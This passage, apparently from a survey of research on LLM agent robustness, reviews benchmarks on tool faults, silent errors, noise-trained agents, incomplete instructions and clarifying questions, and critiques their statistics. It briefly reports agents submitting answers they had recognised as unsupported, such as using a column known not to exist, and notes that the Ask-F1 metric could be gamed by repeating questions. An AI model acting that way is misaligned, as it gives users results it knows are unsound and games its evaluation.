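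The paper's detailed tables don't support its claim that contradictions were the most harmful user noise and that ambiguity did only limited damage. In retail, ambiguity hurt all 17 models more than contradiction did. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 74.1% to 56.2% with ambiguous instructions and to 60.0% with contradictory ones. Ambiguity was also worse for 12 of the 17 models in food delivery. In-store services was the only domain where contradiction was worse for nearly every model, usually by 1 to 3 points.

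The finding that execution failures were the most harmful type of tool noise is better supported. In food delivery, they did the most harm to every model, and GPT-5.2's score dropped from 62.1% to 28.7%. But for in-store services, incomplete replies harmed 13 of 16 models more than execution failures did, and lowered GPT-4.1's score from 59% to 13%.

The detailed tables also contain apparent mistakes. Qwen3-Max's clean success rate in food delivery is 27.0% in the user-noise table but 47.5% in the tool-noise table. On the airline tasks, each model's scores for ambiguous instructions and misleading tool replies are within 0.1 points of each other, which looks like a copying error. The samples are small too. Every clean airline score is a whole multiple of 1/48, which fits 12 tasks with four attempts each. With 48 episodes, the margin of error is up to 14 points.

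Wang and colleagues also varied when the noise arrived, and found that it harmed most models most in the middle of an episode. They suggest that agents are still cautious early on and have few choices left near the end. A simpler explanation may be that agents look up most of their facts in the middle of a task, so noise at that point corrupts more of what they need. To see what happens inside an episode, Wang and colleagues measured entropy (how uncertain a model is about its next words) in a sample of 50 trajectories. Entropy fell as clean episodes went on, started high under user noise, and stayed high from the middle onwards under tool noise.

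An average drop can also hide large differences in how models react to the same noise. *ResiliBench*, presented by Ao, Min and colleagues in 2026, gave models a step-by-step plan for each task, which was either good or contained errors such as missing steps and wrong parameters. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 67.7% of tasks with the good plan and 62.2% with the flawed one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 60.1% to 20.0%. Without any plan, they scored 50.5% and 54.3% respectively, so even a flawed plan helped GPT-4o-mini, but it badly hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash, which probably followed it too closely.

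### Are reasoning models less robust?

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability and robustness are not closely related, and that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they act, are less robust in most scenarios. After reading trajectories, they say that these models tend to treat noise as meaningful and build an elaborate argument around it.

The main table allows a check. Eight models appear in it both with and without reasoning, if one counts ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6 and its separate reasoning version as a pair. Comparing each model with itself is fairer than comparing the two groups, which contain different models. These are the average retention ratios:

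| Tasks and noise | All models, no reasoning | All models, reasoning | Eight pairs, no reasoning | Eight pairs, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, tool noise | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| tau2-bench, user noise | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| VitaBench, tool noise | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| VitaBench, user noise | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Search, tool noise | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

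Under noise, reasoning models kept a larger share of their success than non-reasoning models on tau2-bench and VitaBench, and a smaller share only in search. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had one of the larger gains from reasoning. With tool noise on tau2-bench, it fell from 0.71 to 0.48 without reasoning (68% retained) and from 0.73 to 0.57 with reasoning (78% retained).

Even the search result is weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the difference almost disappears in the eight pairs. Much of the overall difference comes from GPT-4.1 and an early version of DeepSeek-V3, which lost little or nothing to noise and have no reasoning counterpart in the table. The detailed tables give the claim some support on the airline tasks, where the average ratio under tool noise is 0.81 with reasoning and 0.85 without. But those averages are based on 12 tasks and on columns that may contain copying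 errors, and on the retail tasks the ratio is slightly higher with reasoning (0.66) than without (0.64).

Most of the differences between paired models are also small. On tau2-bench under user noise, four of the eight models did better with reasoning and four did worse. This evidence is enough to reject the claim that reasoning models are generally less robust, but not to establish that reasoning makes a model much more robust. Reasoning models may still rationalise noise in particular episodes.

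### Why another test found almost no loss

Tool noise reduced these models' success on tau2-bench by about a third, yet most of the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested scored close to the ceiling when tools failed. Distinguishing three kinds of fault makes these results easier to reconcile. If a fault is recoverable, the same call works on a later attempt. A permanent fault means the call never works again, so the agent needs another way to do the task. A silent fault produces a normal-looking reply with wrong or missing content, and the agent has to notice the problem before it can act on it.

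Rabanser and colleagues used recoverable faults, and their published code repaired most of them before the agent saw them, so the agent saw an error in about 2% of calls. *AgentNoiseBench* includes truncated, false and misleading replies, which come without an error message. But the type of fault can't be the whole explanation, because failures that did produce an error message also did great harm. GPT-5.2 lost more than half of its successes on food-delivery tasks to them, which is unlikely to have happened if it could have completed a task by calling the tool again. Those failures probably either persisted or were very frequent. Wang and colleagues don't state how often they injected noise or whether a repeated call returned a clean result.

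The tests also chose their disruptions differently, one by setting a fixed failure rate in advance and the other by searching for noise that hurt a strong agent. The second then applied a stricter definition of success. Neither result can be used to predict how much performance will drop in everyday use, because that depends on how often the tools fail and whether they recover.

*OrchestraBench* (2026), a smaller experiment, kept the model and the task constant and varied the kind of fault. Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through chains of arithmetic in which each step depended on the one before, with 30 episodes for each of five faults. It always recovered from a failed tool call, by doing the calculation itself. It never recovered from irrelevant material in its context, conflicting results from other agents, or a step taken too early. Retrying didn't help with these hidden faults, because the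 bad information was still there on the second attempt. With 30 episodes, the true recovery rate could be as low as 89% where the measured rate was 100%, and as high as 11% where it was zero. Recovery from failed tool calls dropped to 70% when the same chain was presented as a business task. An airline agent would find it even harder to recover from a failed tool call, because it can't work out for itself which seats are free.

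### When a tool fails for good

A permanent fault tests whether an agent can find another way to complete a task. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) examines this with 830 questions that each have at least two solutions. The questions come from Spider, a set of questions paired with database queries, and include only those whose query contains a smaller query. For example, an agent can find the employees of a company's oldest branch with one function that returns them, or with two functions, one that finds the oldest branch and one that lists the employees of any given branch. The agent has to search 4,450 functions for suitable ones.

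In the disturbed condition, the first function the agent tries for the solution stops working and returns an error message with an instruction to try a different one. A program compares the agent's final answer with the result of the original database query.

| Model | Clean | First route disabled | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% | 0.63 |
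| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% | 0.61 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% | 0.55 |

These drops of 19 to 30 points are far larger than the standard errors, which are less than 2 points. The questions are not fully independent because the researchers expanded them from an original set of 413, but that would not explain drops this large.

An agent can succeed by either route in a clean episode, but a disturbed episode leaves only the route it didn't try first. Part of the drop in performance therefore reflects how hard that second route is to find, so Wang, Hager and colleagues are too strict when they say that ideally the fault would not affect performance at all. In 53% to 66% of the disturbed episodes that failed, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the agent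 never used it.

A disabled function did much more harm when the agent had many functions to choose from. When Qwen 2.5 had only the three relevant functions and did not need to search for them, disabling one reduced its success only slightly. With 81 irrelevant functions added, its success under the same fault fell below 40%. This suggests that the agents could often change plan when the alternative was easy to see, and that their main weakness was finding it among many other functions. Larger versions of Qwen and Llama generally answered more questions, but the fault reduced their performance no less.

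Sometimes there is no other way to complete a task, and the agent should say so. When the researchers supplied only irrelevant functions, Llama 3.3 often gave up early, while Qwen 2.5 tended to continue until it ran out of turns. Their similar scores in the table don't reflect this difference. All of the models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model, because cost limited the researchers to preliminary tests of those.

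### Errors that no tool reports

The shortened flight list that hid both afternoon flights was a silent fault. *RITE* (2026), a test for online shopping agents, defines these faults as wrong values that a tool returns in the correct format and without an error message. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a library of scientific tools, notes that a fault can arise anywhere from the agent, through the connecting software, to the underlying service, so the tool itself isn't always the cause.

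In the standard early experiment, *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave five models a broken calculator. For each of 300 generated sums, such as 9 × (20 + 7), it returned a false result with one digit changed, digits added or removed, or the sign reversed. The models could mostly do the sums without help, but they tended to copy the calculator's answer and sometimes invented a justification for it. Their accuracy fell up to 47 percentage points below their best without a calculator.

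Warning the models that the tool can give incorrect answers helped the weaker models most. When the models reasoned step by step, the warning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% and Command-R+'s from 60% to 84%, but GPT-4's only from 86% to 89%.

Sun and colleagues then mixed in 300 correct calculator results and asked the models only to accept or reject each one. Without a warning, GPT-4 judged 92% of the results correctly and GPT-3.5 judged 79% correctly. The larger models could often spot a wrong result for a calculation they couldn't do themselves, much as a person can tell that a product should end in zero without working it out. But all the models rejected far fewer errors when answers were above a million. Warnings also led the smaller models to reject many correct results, and an airline agent that did the same would keep checking accurate flight lists.

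A calculator's errors are relatively easy to detect because the model can estimate the answer itself. Sun and colleagues found detection harder in a simulated household, where GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether a robot's next action would work and whether the robot had correctly recognised the objects in front of it. The best F1 scores, which penalise both missed errors and false alarms, were between 60 and 69 out of 100.

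Experiments in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) suggest that silent faults remain the hardest kind for agents to handle. The paper also describes ToolMaze, a test that includes temporary and permanent versions of both announced and silent faults. Recovery fell most when faults were silent, because agents trusted the corrupted results.

Graders can also miss silent faults. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), agents completed about two thirds of their episodes despite faults copied from real incidents in working software. The corrupted value spread into later steps in roughly one in five of the episodes where the researchers could trace it, and about two thirds of the episodes where it spread still passed. For example, an agent could book the correct flight but tell the customer the wrong baggage limit, and a grader that checked only the booking would record a success. This is a good reason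 to check the steps as well as the outcome, as *AgentNoiseBench* does, even if its rule is too harsh on agents that recover.

Automatic checks on tool results catch some of these errors. The detector in *Outcome Monitors* flagged 25 of 30 faults that broke a rule about structured data, such as a value outside its normal range, but only 6 of 27 that corrupted text while leaving it plausible. Such a detector would probably flag a negative ticket price but miss a wrong city name.

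### Training with noise

Most agents learn in clean environments, so practice with noise might help. *Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, May 2026) tested this on two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Each model attempted every training task 64 times, and reinforcement learning made the choices in its better attempts more likely.

Training began without noise. Whenever the gap between success rates with and without noise fell below 5 points, the noise became more frequent and more severe, though at most half of the attempts included it. Noisy attempts were compared only with each other, so that a good attempt under difficult conditions wasn't judged against an easier clean one.

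The following success rates are for Qwen3-8B on VitaBench's food-delivery tasks:

| Training | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.75% | 11.75% |
| Without noise | 21.25% | 16.00% |
| Noise in every attempt | 14.75% | 13.25% |
| Noise in some attempts, fixed difficulty | 21.50% | 20.00% |
| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 22.25% | 21.50% |

The retention ratio was 0.75 after training without noise and 0.97 after training with the full method. Adding noise to every training attempt produced worse results than adding none, even in noisy tests, and removed most of the benefit of training. Most of the improvement came from mixing clean and noisy attempts, and increasing the difficulty during training added a little more.

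Across six sets of tasks and both models, the full method beat the same learning algorithm trained without noise by an average of about 4 points in noisy tests and 1.5 points in clean ones. The individual gains in clean tests, between 0.5 and 3 points, are too small to distinguish from chance, but all 12 comparisons favoured the full method. The results show no sign that training with noise lowers success in clean tests.

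It does make the agent wordier. On retail tasks, Qwen3-8B wrote about twice as much text outside its reasoning in both clean and noisy conditions. The amount of reasoning hardly changed under noise, so total text rose by only about 15% in noisy episodes, and by 24% in clean ones. But the agent made fewer tool calls, 11.4 per noisy episode instead of 13.7. Whether that saves money depends on the price of a call.

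The noisy tests came from *AgentNoiseBench*, which several of the same researchers helped build, and every kind of noise used in training also appears there. Chen and colleagues used different tasks and a different model to write the training noise, so the agents can't have memorised the test. But they may have learned to handle these kinds of noise without getting better at handling unfamiliar ones. A fairer test would leave one kind of noise, such as false tool replies, out of training and measure whether the agents can still handle it.

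## Do agents notice when the instructions are incomplete?

A customer's request for "a later flight" is ambiguous because she may want a later departure on the same day or a flight on a later day, and either reading leads to a complete booking. If she asks to move her trip to another day but doesn't say which, her request is underspecified, because no reading supplies the date. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction and studies only underspecified requests. The ambiguous requests in AgentNoiseBench stayed solvable, but an agent can't complete a badly underspecified task unless it finds or guesses the missing fact.

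### When a question is worth asking

Asking has a price. Pu and colleagues list three parts of it: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and the trust that a user loses in an agent that keeps asking. Suppose the airline agent's best guess at the missing date is right with probability $q$, a wrong booking costs $L$ to undo, and a question costs $c$. If the customer will certainly know the answer, the agent should ask when

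$$(1-q)\,L > c$$

Suppose the agent guesses the date correctly 70% of the time, a wrong booking costs $150 and a question costs $3. Guessing then costs $45 on average, so the agent should ask. It would need to be more than 98% sure of the date before guessing became cheaper. If the agent is instead choosing between two similar aisle seats, and a wrong guess costs $2 and is as likely as a right one, guessing costs $1 on average and the agent should pick a seat without asking.

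If the customer can answer only with probability $r$, the left side becomes $r(1-q)L$. Checking her booking history may be better than asking or guessing. Pu and colleagues measure the benefit of questions and count how many agents ask, but leave the full calculation, including a penalty for each question, to future work.

### Taking a fact out of a task

Pu and colleagues at the data company Scale AI built a procedure that turns complete tasks into incomplete ones. They started from three existing sets of tasks: TheAgentCompany, where agents do office work in a simulated software firm; SWE-Bench Pro, where they repair real software; and MCP-Atlas, where they choose among tools from many services.

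A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, first splits each prompt into segments, which are small pieces of information that an editor could remove. It labels each segment as a goal, a constraint, an input or context. In the airline request, changing the ticket is the goal, the $100 limit is a constraint, the booking number is an input, and the airline's own meaning of "flexible fare" is context. The model then gives each segment two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criticality is how badly the task would fail with the wrong value, and guessability is how easily the agent could recover the right one. Together they set the order of removal:

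$$\text{priority} = \text{criticality}\times(1-\text{guessability})$$

The name of a required output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent cannot discover it from its environment. The name of an input file scores 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent may find the file by listing the folder.

Next, the model removes one or two segments by deleting them, making them vague or making them generic. One office task asks the agent to format a spreadsheet, and two of its segments change like this:

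| Version | Colour of the header cells | Position of the values |
|---|---|---|
| Original | "skyblue (#87CEEB)" | "horizontally centered in their cells" |
| Deleted | No colour given | "in their cells" |
| Vague | "a specific shade of blue" | "centered in their cells" |
| Generic | "an appropriate color" | "suitably aligned in their cells" |

The edits differ in how easily an agent could notice or fill the gap. Telling an agent to keep values "in their cells" makes so little sense that the agent may realize something is missing. An instruction that still says "centered" has lost almost no information. In another variant, the model removed the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, but the agent still had to create a file with a column headed "Total Earnings", so it could probably infer the calculation.

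The scores are therefore only predictions, and Pu and colleagues check them by running agents on each variant, normally three times. If every run fails, the variant is outcome-critical. If at least one run succeeds but the runs end differently, it is divergent. If all the runs succeed in the same way, it is benign. Sometimes the runs fail identically because the shortened prompt has become a different but valid task, such as asking for all users instead of users aged 18 to 34. A language model looks for such cases and discards them.

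Three failed runs are weak evidence that a fact is critical. An agent with a 20% chance of success on each run will fail all three about half the time (0.8³ is 51%), so some variants labelled outcome-critical are tasks the agent can complete without the missing fact. Four of the 13 tasks chosen from TheAgentCompany were not completed by any reference model even with full instructions, so variants of those four will nearly always fail, whatever the editor removes.

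The final collection has 285 variants, all made by deletion:

| Source | Outcome-critical | Divergent | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| TheAgentCompany | 40 | 30 | 15 | 85 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 31 | 34 | 35 | 100 |

### What the missing facts cost

Pu and colleagues tested five models from late 2025, with and without a tool for putting questions to a simulated user who knows the original prompt. These are the results on MCP-Atlas, where success means that at least one of three attempts passed:

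| Model | Complete | One removed | One removed, can ask | Two removed | Two removed, can ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 60.5% | 73.7% | 38.7% | 80.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 50.0% | 71.1% | 43.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 44.7% | 68.4% | 40.3% | 77.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 44.7% | 76.3% | 35.5% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 52.6% | 63.2% | 38.7% | 66.1% |

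Claude Opus 4.5 regained 13.2 points by asking the user questions when one segment was missing and 41.9 points when two were. Pu and colleagues suggest that the user has more to tell in the second case. That explains a larger gain, but not why four of the five models had a higher final success rate with two segments missing than with one. Perhaps a larger gap is easier to notice. The difference could also be chance, because the samples are small. The 100 variants lack 162 segments in total, so 38 lack one and 62 lack two. Claude Opus 4.5's 13.2-point gain comes from five variants, and the 7-point difference between its two final scores has a margin of error of about 17 points.

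When the question tool was available, the agents' standing instructions also warned that the task might lack critical information and told them to ask for missing details. The results therefore show how well an agent finds a gap after being told to look for one, and customers rarely give an airline agent such a warning.

### Did the selection create the drop?

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro are the only models with perfect scores in the "complete" column because Pu and colleagues kept only the MCP-Atlas tasks that each of the three had completed at least once in three attempts. Their scores would probably have been lower on a new set of attempts. If a model has a 50% chance of success on every attempt, it completes 87.5% of tasks at least once in three attempts. Keeping only those tasks gives it a baseline of 100%. Three new attempts at the same tasks would again give 87.5%, a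 drop of 12.5 points with nothing removed.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash were not used in that selection, so their results can help check whether it exaggerated the drop. Over all 100 variants, their success rates fell by 48 and 49 points, compared with 53 to 58 points for the three models that were used. Selection may have added a few points to the reported drop, but it can't account for most of it.

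The size of the average drop is less meaningful because it depends on the mix of variants. Pu and colleagues generated 666 variants from MCP-Atlas and sampled 100 to get the mix they chose, which was 50 outcome-critical, 30 divergent and 20 benign. Without questions, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14% of the outcome-critical variants, 73% of the divergent ones and 90% of the benign ones, which averages 47%. With the mix they used for SWE-Bench Pro, the same rates would average 61%. Neither average measures how much an ordinary user's omissions would matter.

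Using the same runs to label the variants and score the model would be a more serious problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 succeeded without questions on 0% of the outcome-critical variants, 100% of the divergent ones and 100% of the benign ones. The definitions produce exactly these scores if GPT-5.2's own runs set the labels. Pu and colleagues don't say whose runs they used for labelling, but fresh runs would be unlikely to match the labels perfectly. If this inference is right, GPT-5.2's overall score of 69% only reflects how many variants in the sample were labelled divergent (34) or benign (35).

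It would also inflate the benefit of asking. GPT-5.2's score rose by 22 points when it could ask questions, and the whole gain came from the 31 variants it had failed. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of those variants without asking, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 26%, so the missing facts did not make them all impossible. If GPT-5.2 had also solved 26% on a second try without asking, about 8 of its 22 extra successes would have come without any question. Running the incomplete tasks again, still without the question tool, would measure how many it solves on a second try alone.

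The MCP-Atlas labels look sounder. Each of the five models succeeded on only 8% to 14% of the outcome-critical variants, so the missing facts probably mattered to every model. None scored zero, so the scored runs were probably separate from the labelling runs.

### Too many questions or too few

To compare how efficiently models ask, Pu and colleagues divide the points gained by the number of questions:

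$$\text{gain per question} = \frac{\text{success with questions}-\text{success without}}{\text{number of questions asked}}$$

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 points from 186 questions, or 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 also gained 32 points, but from about 480 questions, or 0.07 per question. This score divides the gain by the total number of questions over all 300 episodes, so running more episodes would lower it without any change in the agent. It also favours agents that rarely ask. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score overall, 0.24, on TheAgentCompany, where its gain of 4.8 points amounts to about four variants.

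GPT-5.2 asked questions most often in all three sets. A language model judged that GPT-5.2 asked too many questions, or needless ones, in 38% of the episodes where it asked any, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of episodes and Gemini 3 Pro in 12%, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of episodes on TheAgentCompany but only 11% on SWE-Bench Pro.

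Whether GPT-5.2 asked too many questions depends on how much of a burden each question is. On MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained as much with fewer than half as many questions, so many of GPT-5.2's questions there look wasted. But on SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 reached 91% with questions, the highest of the four models tested, although the labelling problem probably exaggerates its gain.

Agents can respond to that price if someone tells them about it. Pu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different descriptions of the user and measured its average progress through each task's checkpoints:

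| Description of the user | Questions | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive, interrupt only if necessary | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Supervisor waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, the next 62 added 0.11 each, and the last 80 added only 0.03 each. The average for the waiting supervisor, 0.10, is much higher than the gain per question over those last 80. An agent deciding whether to ask once more needs to know how much the next question would add, not the average for the earlier ones.

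### When the answer arrives

A question can also come too late. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) took 84 of the LHAW variants and controlled when the agent learned the missing fact. They disabled the question tool and inserted the fact as a message from the user ("By the way, ...") after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the actions that the same model needed with complete instructions. In two more conditions, the agent received the fact at the start or not at all. They tested three models on every set and added DeepSeek V3.2 on MCP-Atlas. Each model attempted each variant three times per condition, for a total of 6,048 runs.

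These are success rates in at least one of three runs, for missing goals and inputs:

| Missing fact | At the start | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

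On MCP-Atlas, supplying a missing goal helped early in the task but made almost no difference from 70% of the way through. An agent that has worked towards the wrong output has to start again, whereas one that doesn't know which table to read can often find out by looking. But the 10% point hardly differs from the start, because MCP-Atlas tasks took 6 to 20 actions and the message nearly always came at the first one. In a six-action task, the 30% message came at the first action too. The row also covers only 18 pairs of a variant and a model. The fall from 78% to 50% is a difference of five pairs, which is within the margin of error if the pairs are independent, though the fall from 78% to 39% is not.

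The window was wider on SWE-Bench Pro, where agents that learned the goal after 90% of the usual number of actions still succeeded 71% of the time, against 46% for agents that never learned it. Across all sets and types of missing fact, Gulati and colleagues' full results include 22 comparisons between getting an answer late, at 70% or 90%, and getting no answer. The late answer did better in 12, equally well in four and worse in six. In their abstract, they nevertheless claim that deferring any type of clarification past the middle leaves an agent worse off than never asking.

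The paper argues that the effect of timing depends on the task, not the model, because models tend to succeed on the same variants. But a hard variant is hard for every model whenever the answer comes, so this agreement doesn't show that timing affects the models in the same way. The agreement was strongest on TheAgentCompany, where timing made almost no difference to success. Late answers there still wasted effort. By the 90% mark, about 22% of the agent's earlier actions were ones it would not have taken with complete instructions.

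Gulati and colleagues then let three models decide whether and when to ask in 300 episodes on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its episodes, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. They conclude that no model asks at the best time. But their estimate of the best time to ask about goals comes mainly from MCP-Atlas, and on TheAgentCompany goal information didn't reliably help at any point, so the rates of asking are more informative than the timing. Pu and colleagues had tested the same three models on TheAgentCompany, with the same warning that information might be missing, and found that they asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of episodes. The choice of tasks and the surrounding software differed between the two studies, and either could have changed how often the models asked.

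### Gaps that appear during the work

An agent can sometimes notice on first reading that a prompt is missing a sentence. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), also from Scale AI, was designed around gaps that an agent discovers only after it has started work. Half of its 300 tasks are software repairs and half are database queries, and human experts planted three to five "blockers" in each task. Of the 1,131 blockers, 42% are missing facts, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one task is to count the "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, with no definition of how short a quick stop is. Common defaults, such as retrying three times, don't qualify as blockers because an experienced programmer could guess them.

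The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions. The colleague is a language model that answers if a question targets a particular blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". When Trinh and colleagues removed Claude Opus 4.6's access to the database, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The agent therefore couldn't notice most of the blockers until it had explored the database.

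Two measures cover the two ways of asking badly. Precision is the share of questions that target a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent resolves by asking. Needless questions lower the first and missed gaps lower the second. Ask-F1 combines them:

$$\text{Ask-F1} = \frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

An agent that resolves four of five blockers but asks 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has a recall of 80%, a precision of 8% and an Ask-F1 of 14.5%. Trinh and colleagues say that this structure prevents agents from gaming the metric by asking many questions. But the published formula counts repeats of relevant questions, so an agent with one relevant question and three irrelevant ones could raise its precision from 25% to 63% by asking the relevant one four more times. Ask-F1 also gives precision and recall equal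 weight, regardless of what a question or a mistake costs. For the airline, a wrong date costs 50 times as much as a question, so recall should count for far more than precision.

The results below include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the newest models in the comparison. Success again means at least one correct result in three attempts. The last three columns combine both kinds of task.

| Model | Success, software | Success, database | Precision | Recall | Ask-F1 |
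|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 32% | 27% | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 15% | 39% | 36% | 50% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9% | 39% | 40% | 49% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5% | 35% | 39% | 48% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 17% | 53% | 25% | 34% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2% | 5% | 56% | 18% | 28% |

When the instructions included all the answers, the four older models in this table succeeded on 67% to 85% of the software tasks and 86% to 91% of the database tasks. As in LHAW, task selection affected the scores both with full information and without asking. Trinh and colleagues chose tasks that strong models could mostly solve with full information, and dropped any that reference models solved more than 5% of the time without asking.

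The middle result, with the question tool, was not fixed in advance, but it exaggerates how bad agents are at asking questions, because an agent must resolve every blocker to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each of four independent blockers would resolve all four in 14% of attempts, and at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a recall of 61% on database tasks, so its fall in success rate from 91% to 39% is about what the calculation predicts. The calculation fits GPT-5.4 poorly. Its recall of 23% on those tasks would predict a success rate below 1%, but it succeeded on 17%. Its successful questions may have been concentrated in a few tasks.

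GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 mostly failed by not asking. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four blockers. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6, but many were too broad to get an answer. GPT-5.5 had twice the recall of GPT-5.4 at the same precision, which suggests that asking can improve quickly from one model to the next. GPT-5.5's overall success rate of 29% is not clearly better than that of Claude Opus 4.7, which Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard lists at 27.7% with a margin of error of 5.3 points. However, GPT-5.5's lead on software tasks is too large to be explained by chance.

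An agent that notices a gap does not always act on it. In one database task, GPT-5.4 read that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist and used it anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes stated in its reasoning that it could not complete a task but still submitted an answer.

### Teaching or telling agents to ask

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model gained 0.3 points for each question that found a new blocker and lost 0.1 for each that missed or repeated one. At the end, it also gained points equal to the fraction of blockers it had found. In a task with four blockers, finding one is therefore worth 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so asking a question raises the expected score if its chance of finding a new blocker is above about 15%. This is the expected-value rule from the airline example, with a fixed penalty for unsuccessful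 questions. Training improved precision, recall and task success. Training on database queries also improved the model's questions in software repair tasks, and vice versa. The tests used only 30 new tasks of each kind.

Changing an agent's tools and instructions can greatly affect how often it asks questions and succeeds. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in May 2026 with the scaffolds that programmers use. With default settings, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex succeeded on 7% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's Claude Code on 3%. Some of these scaffolds discourage or block questions once the agent has begun to write code. The researchers then added a separate question tool and much firmer instructions, which told the agent that it must ask and would fail otherwise. Codex's success rate rose to 53%, and its questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7.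 Claude Code reached only 15% with the best settings they found, and it responded more to a rule against inferring answers from existing code than to an order to ask.

These orders suit HiL-Bench because every task in it has at least three gaps. For the same reason, the benchmark cannot test whether an agent under the same orders would also question a customer who had already given her date, destination and price limit. The benign variants in LHAW come closer to testing this. GPT-5.2's success on the 20 benign MCP-Atlas variants fell from 95% to 85% when it could ask questions, but that is a difference of only two variants, too few to tell whether needless questions did any harm.

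## What happens when the user changes the goal midway?

*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes between revealing a detail of a task and revising the task. When the airline's customer supplies a missing date, she reveals a detail, and the agent knows more about what she already wanted. When she writes that her meeting has moved to Detroit, she revises the task, and work that was correct a minute ago becomes wrong.

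### What to keep, undo and redo

Suppose the agent has already moved her Chicago ticket to an afternoon flight on 14 May when her next message arrives. What it should do depends on the kind of change:

| Change | Her message | Keep | Undo | Redo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added requirement | She also wants an aisle seat | The flight, if it has one free | Nothing else | The choice of seat |
| Replaced goal | The meeting has moved to Detroit | Date, price limit, afternoon departure | The Chicago booking | The search and the booking |
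| Withdrawn instruction | The $100 limit no longer applies | The booking, for now | Choices made because of the limit | The search, in case a better flight exists |
| Return to an abandoned goal | Detroit is off, so Chicago after all | Her preferences | The Detroit booking | A fresh check of Chicago seats and prices |

When the user changes an instruction, the agent should keep the work that doesn't depend on it and reconsider the rest. *Apodex 1.1* (2026), a developer's account of its own research agent, describes a task board that works this way. If a message revises an entry on the board but leaves the required result unchanged, the agent cancels only the entries that depend on the revised one. If the objective changes, the agent starts a new task but carries over any work that is still valid.

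Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, write the first three changes as operations on a set of goals $G$:

$$\text{Add: } G\cup\{g\},\qquad \text{Replace: } (G\setminus\{g\})\cup\{g'\},\qquad \text{Delete: } G\setminus\{g\}$$

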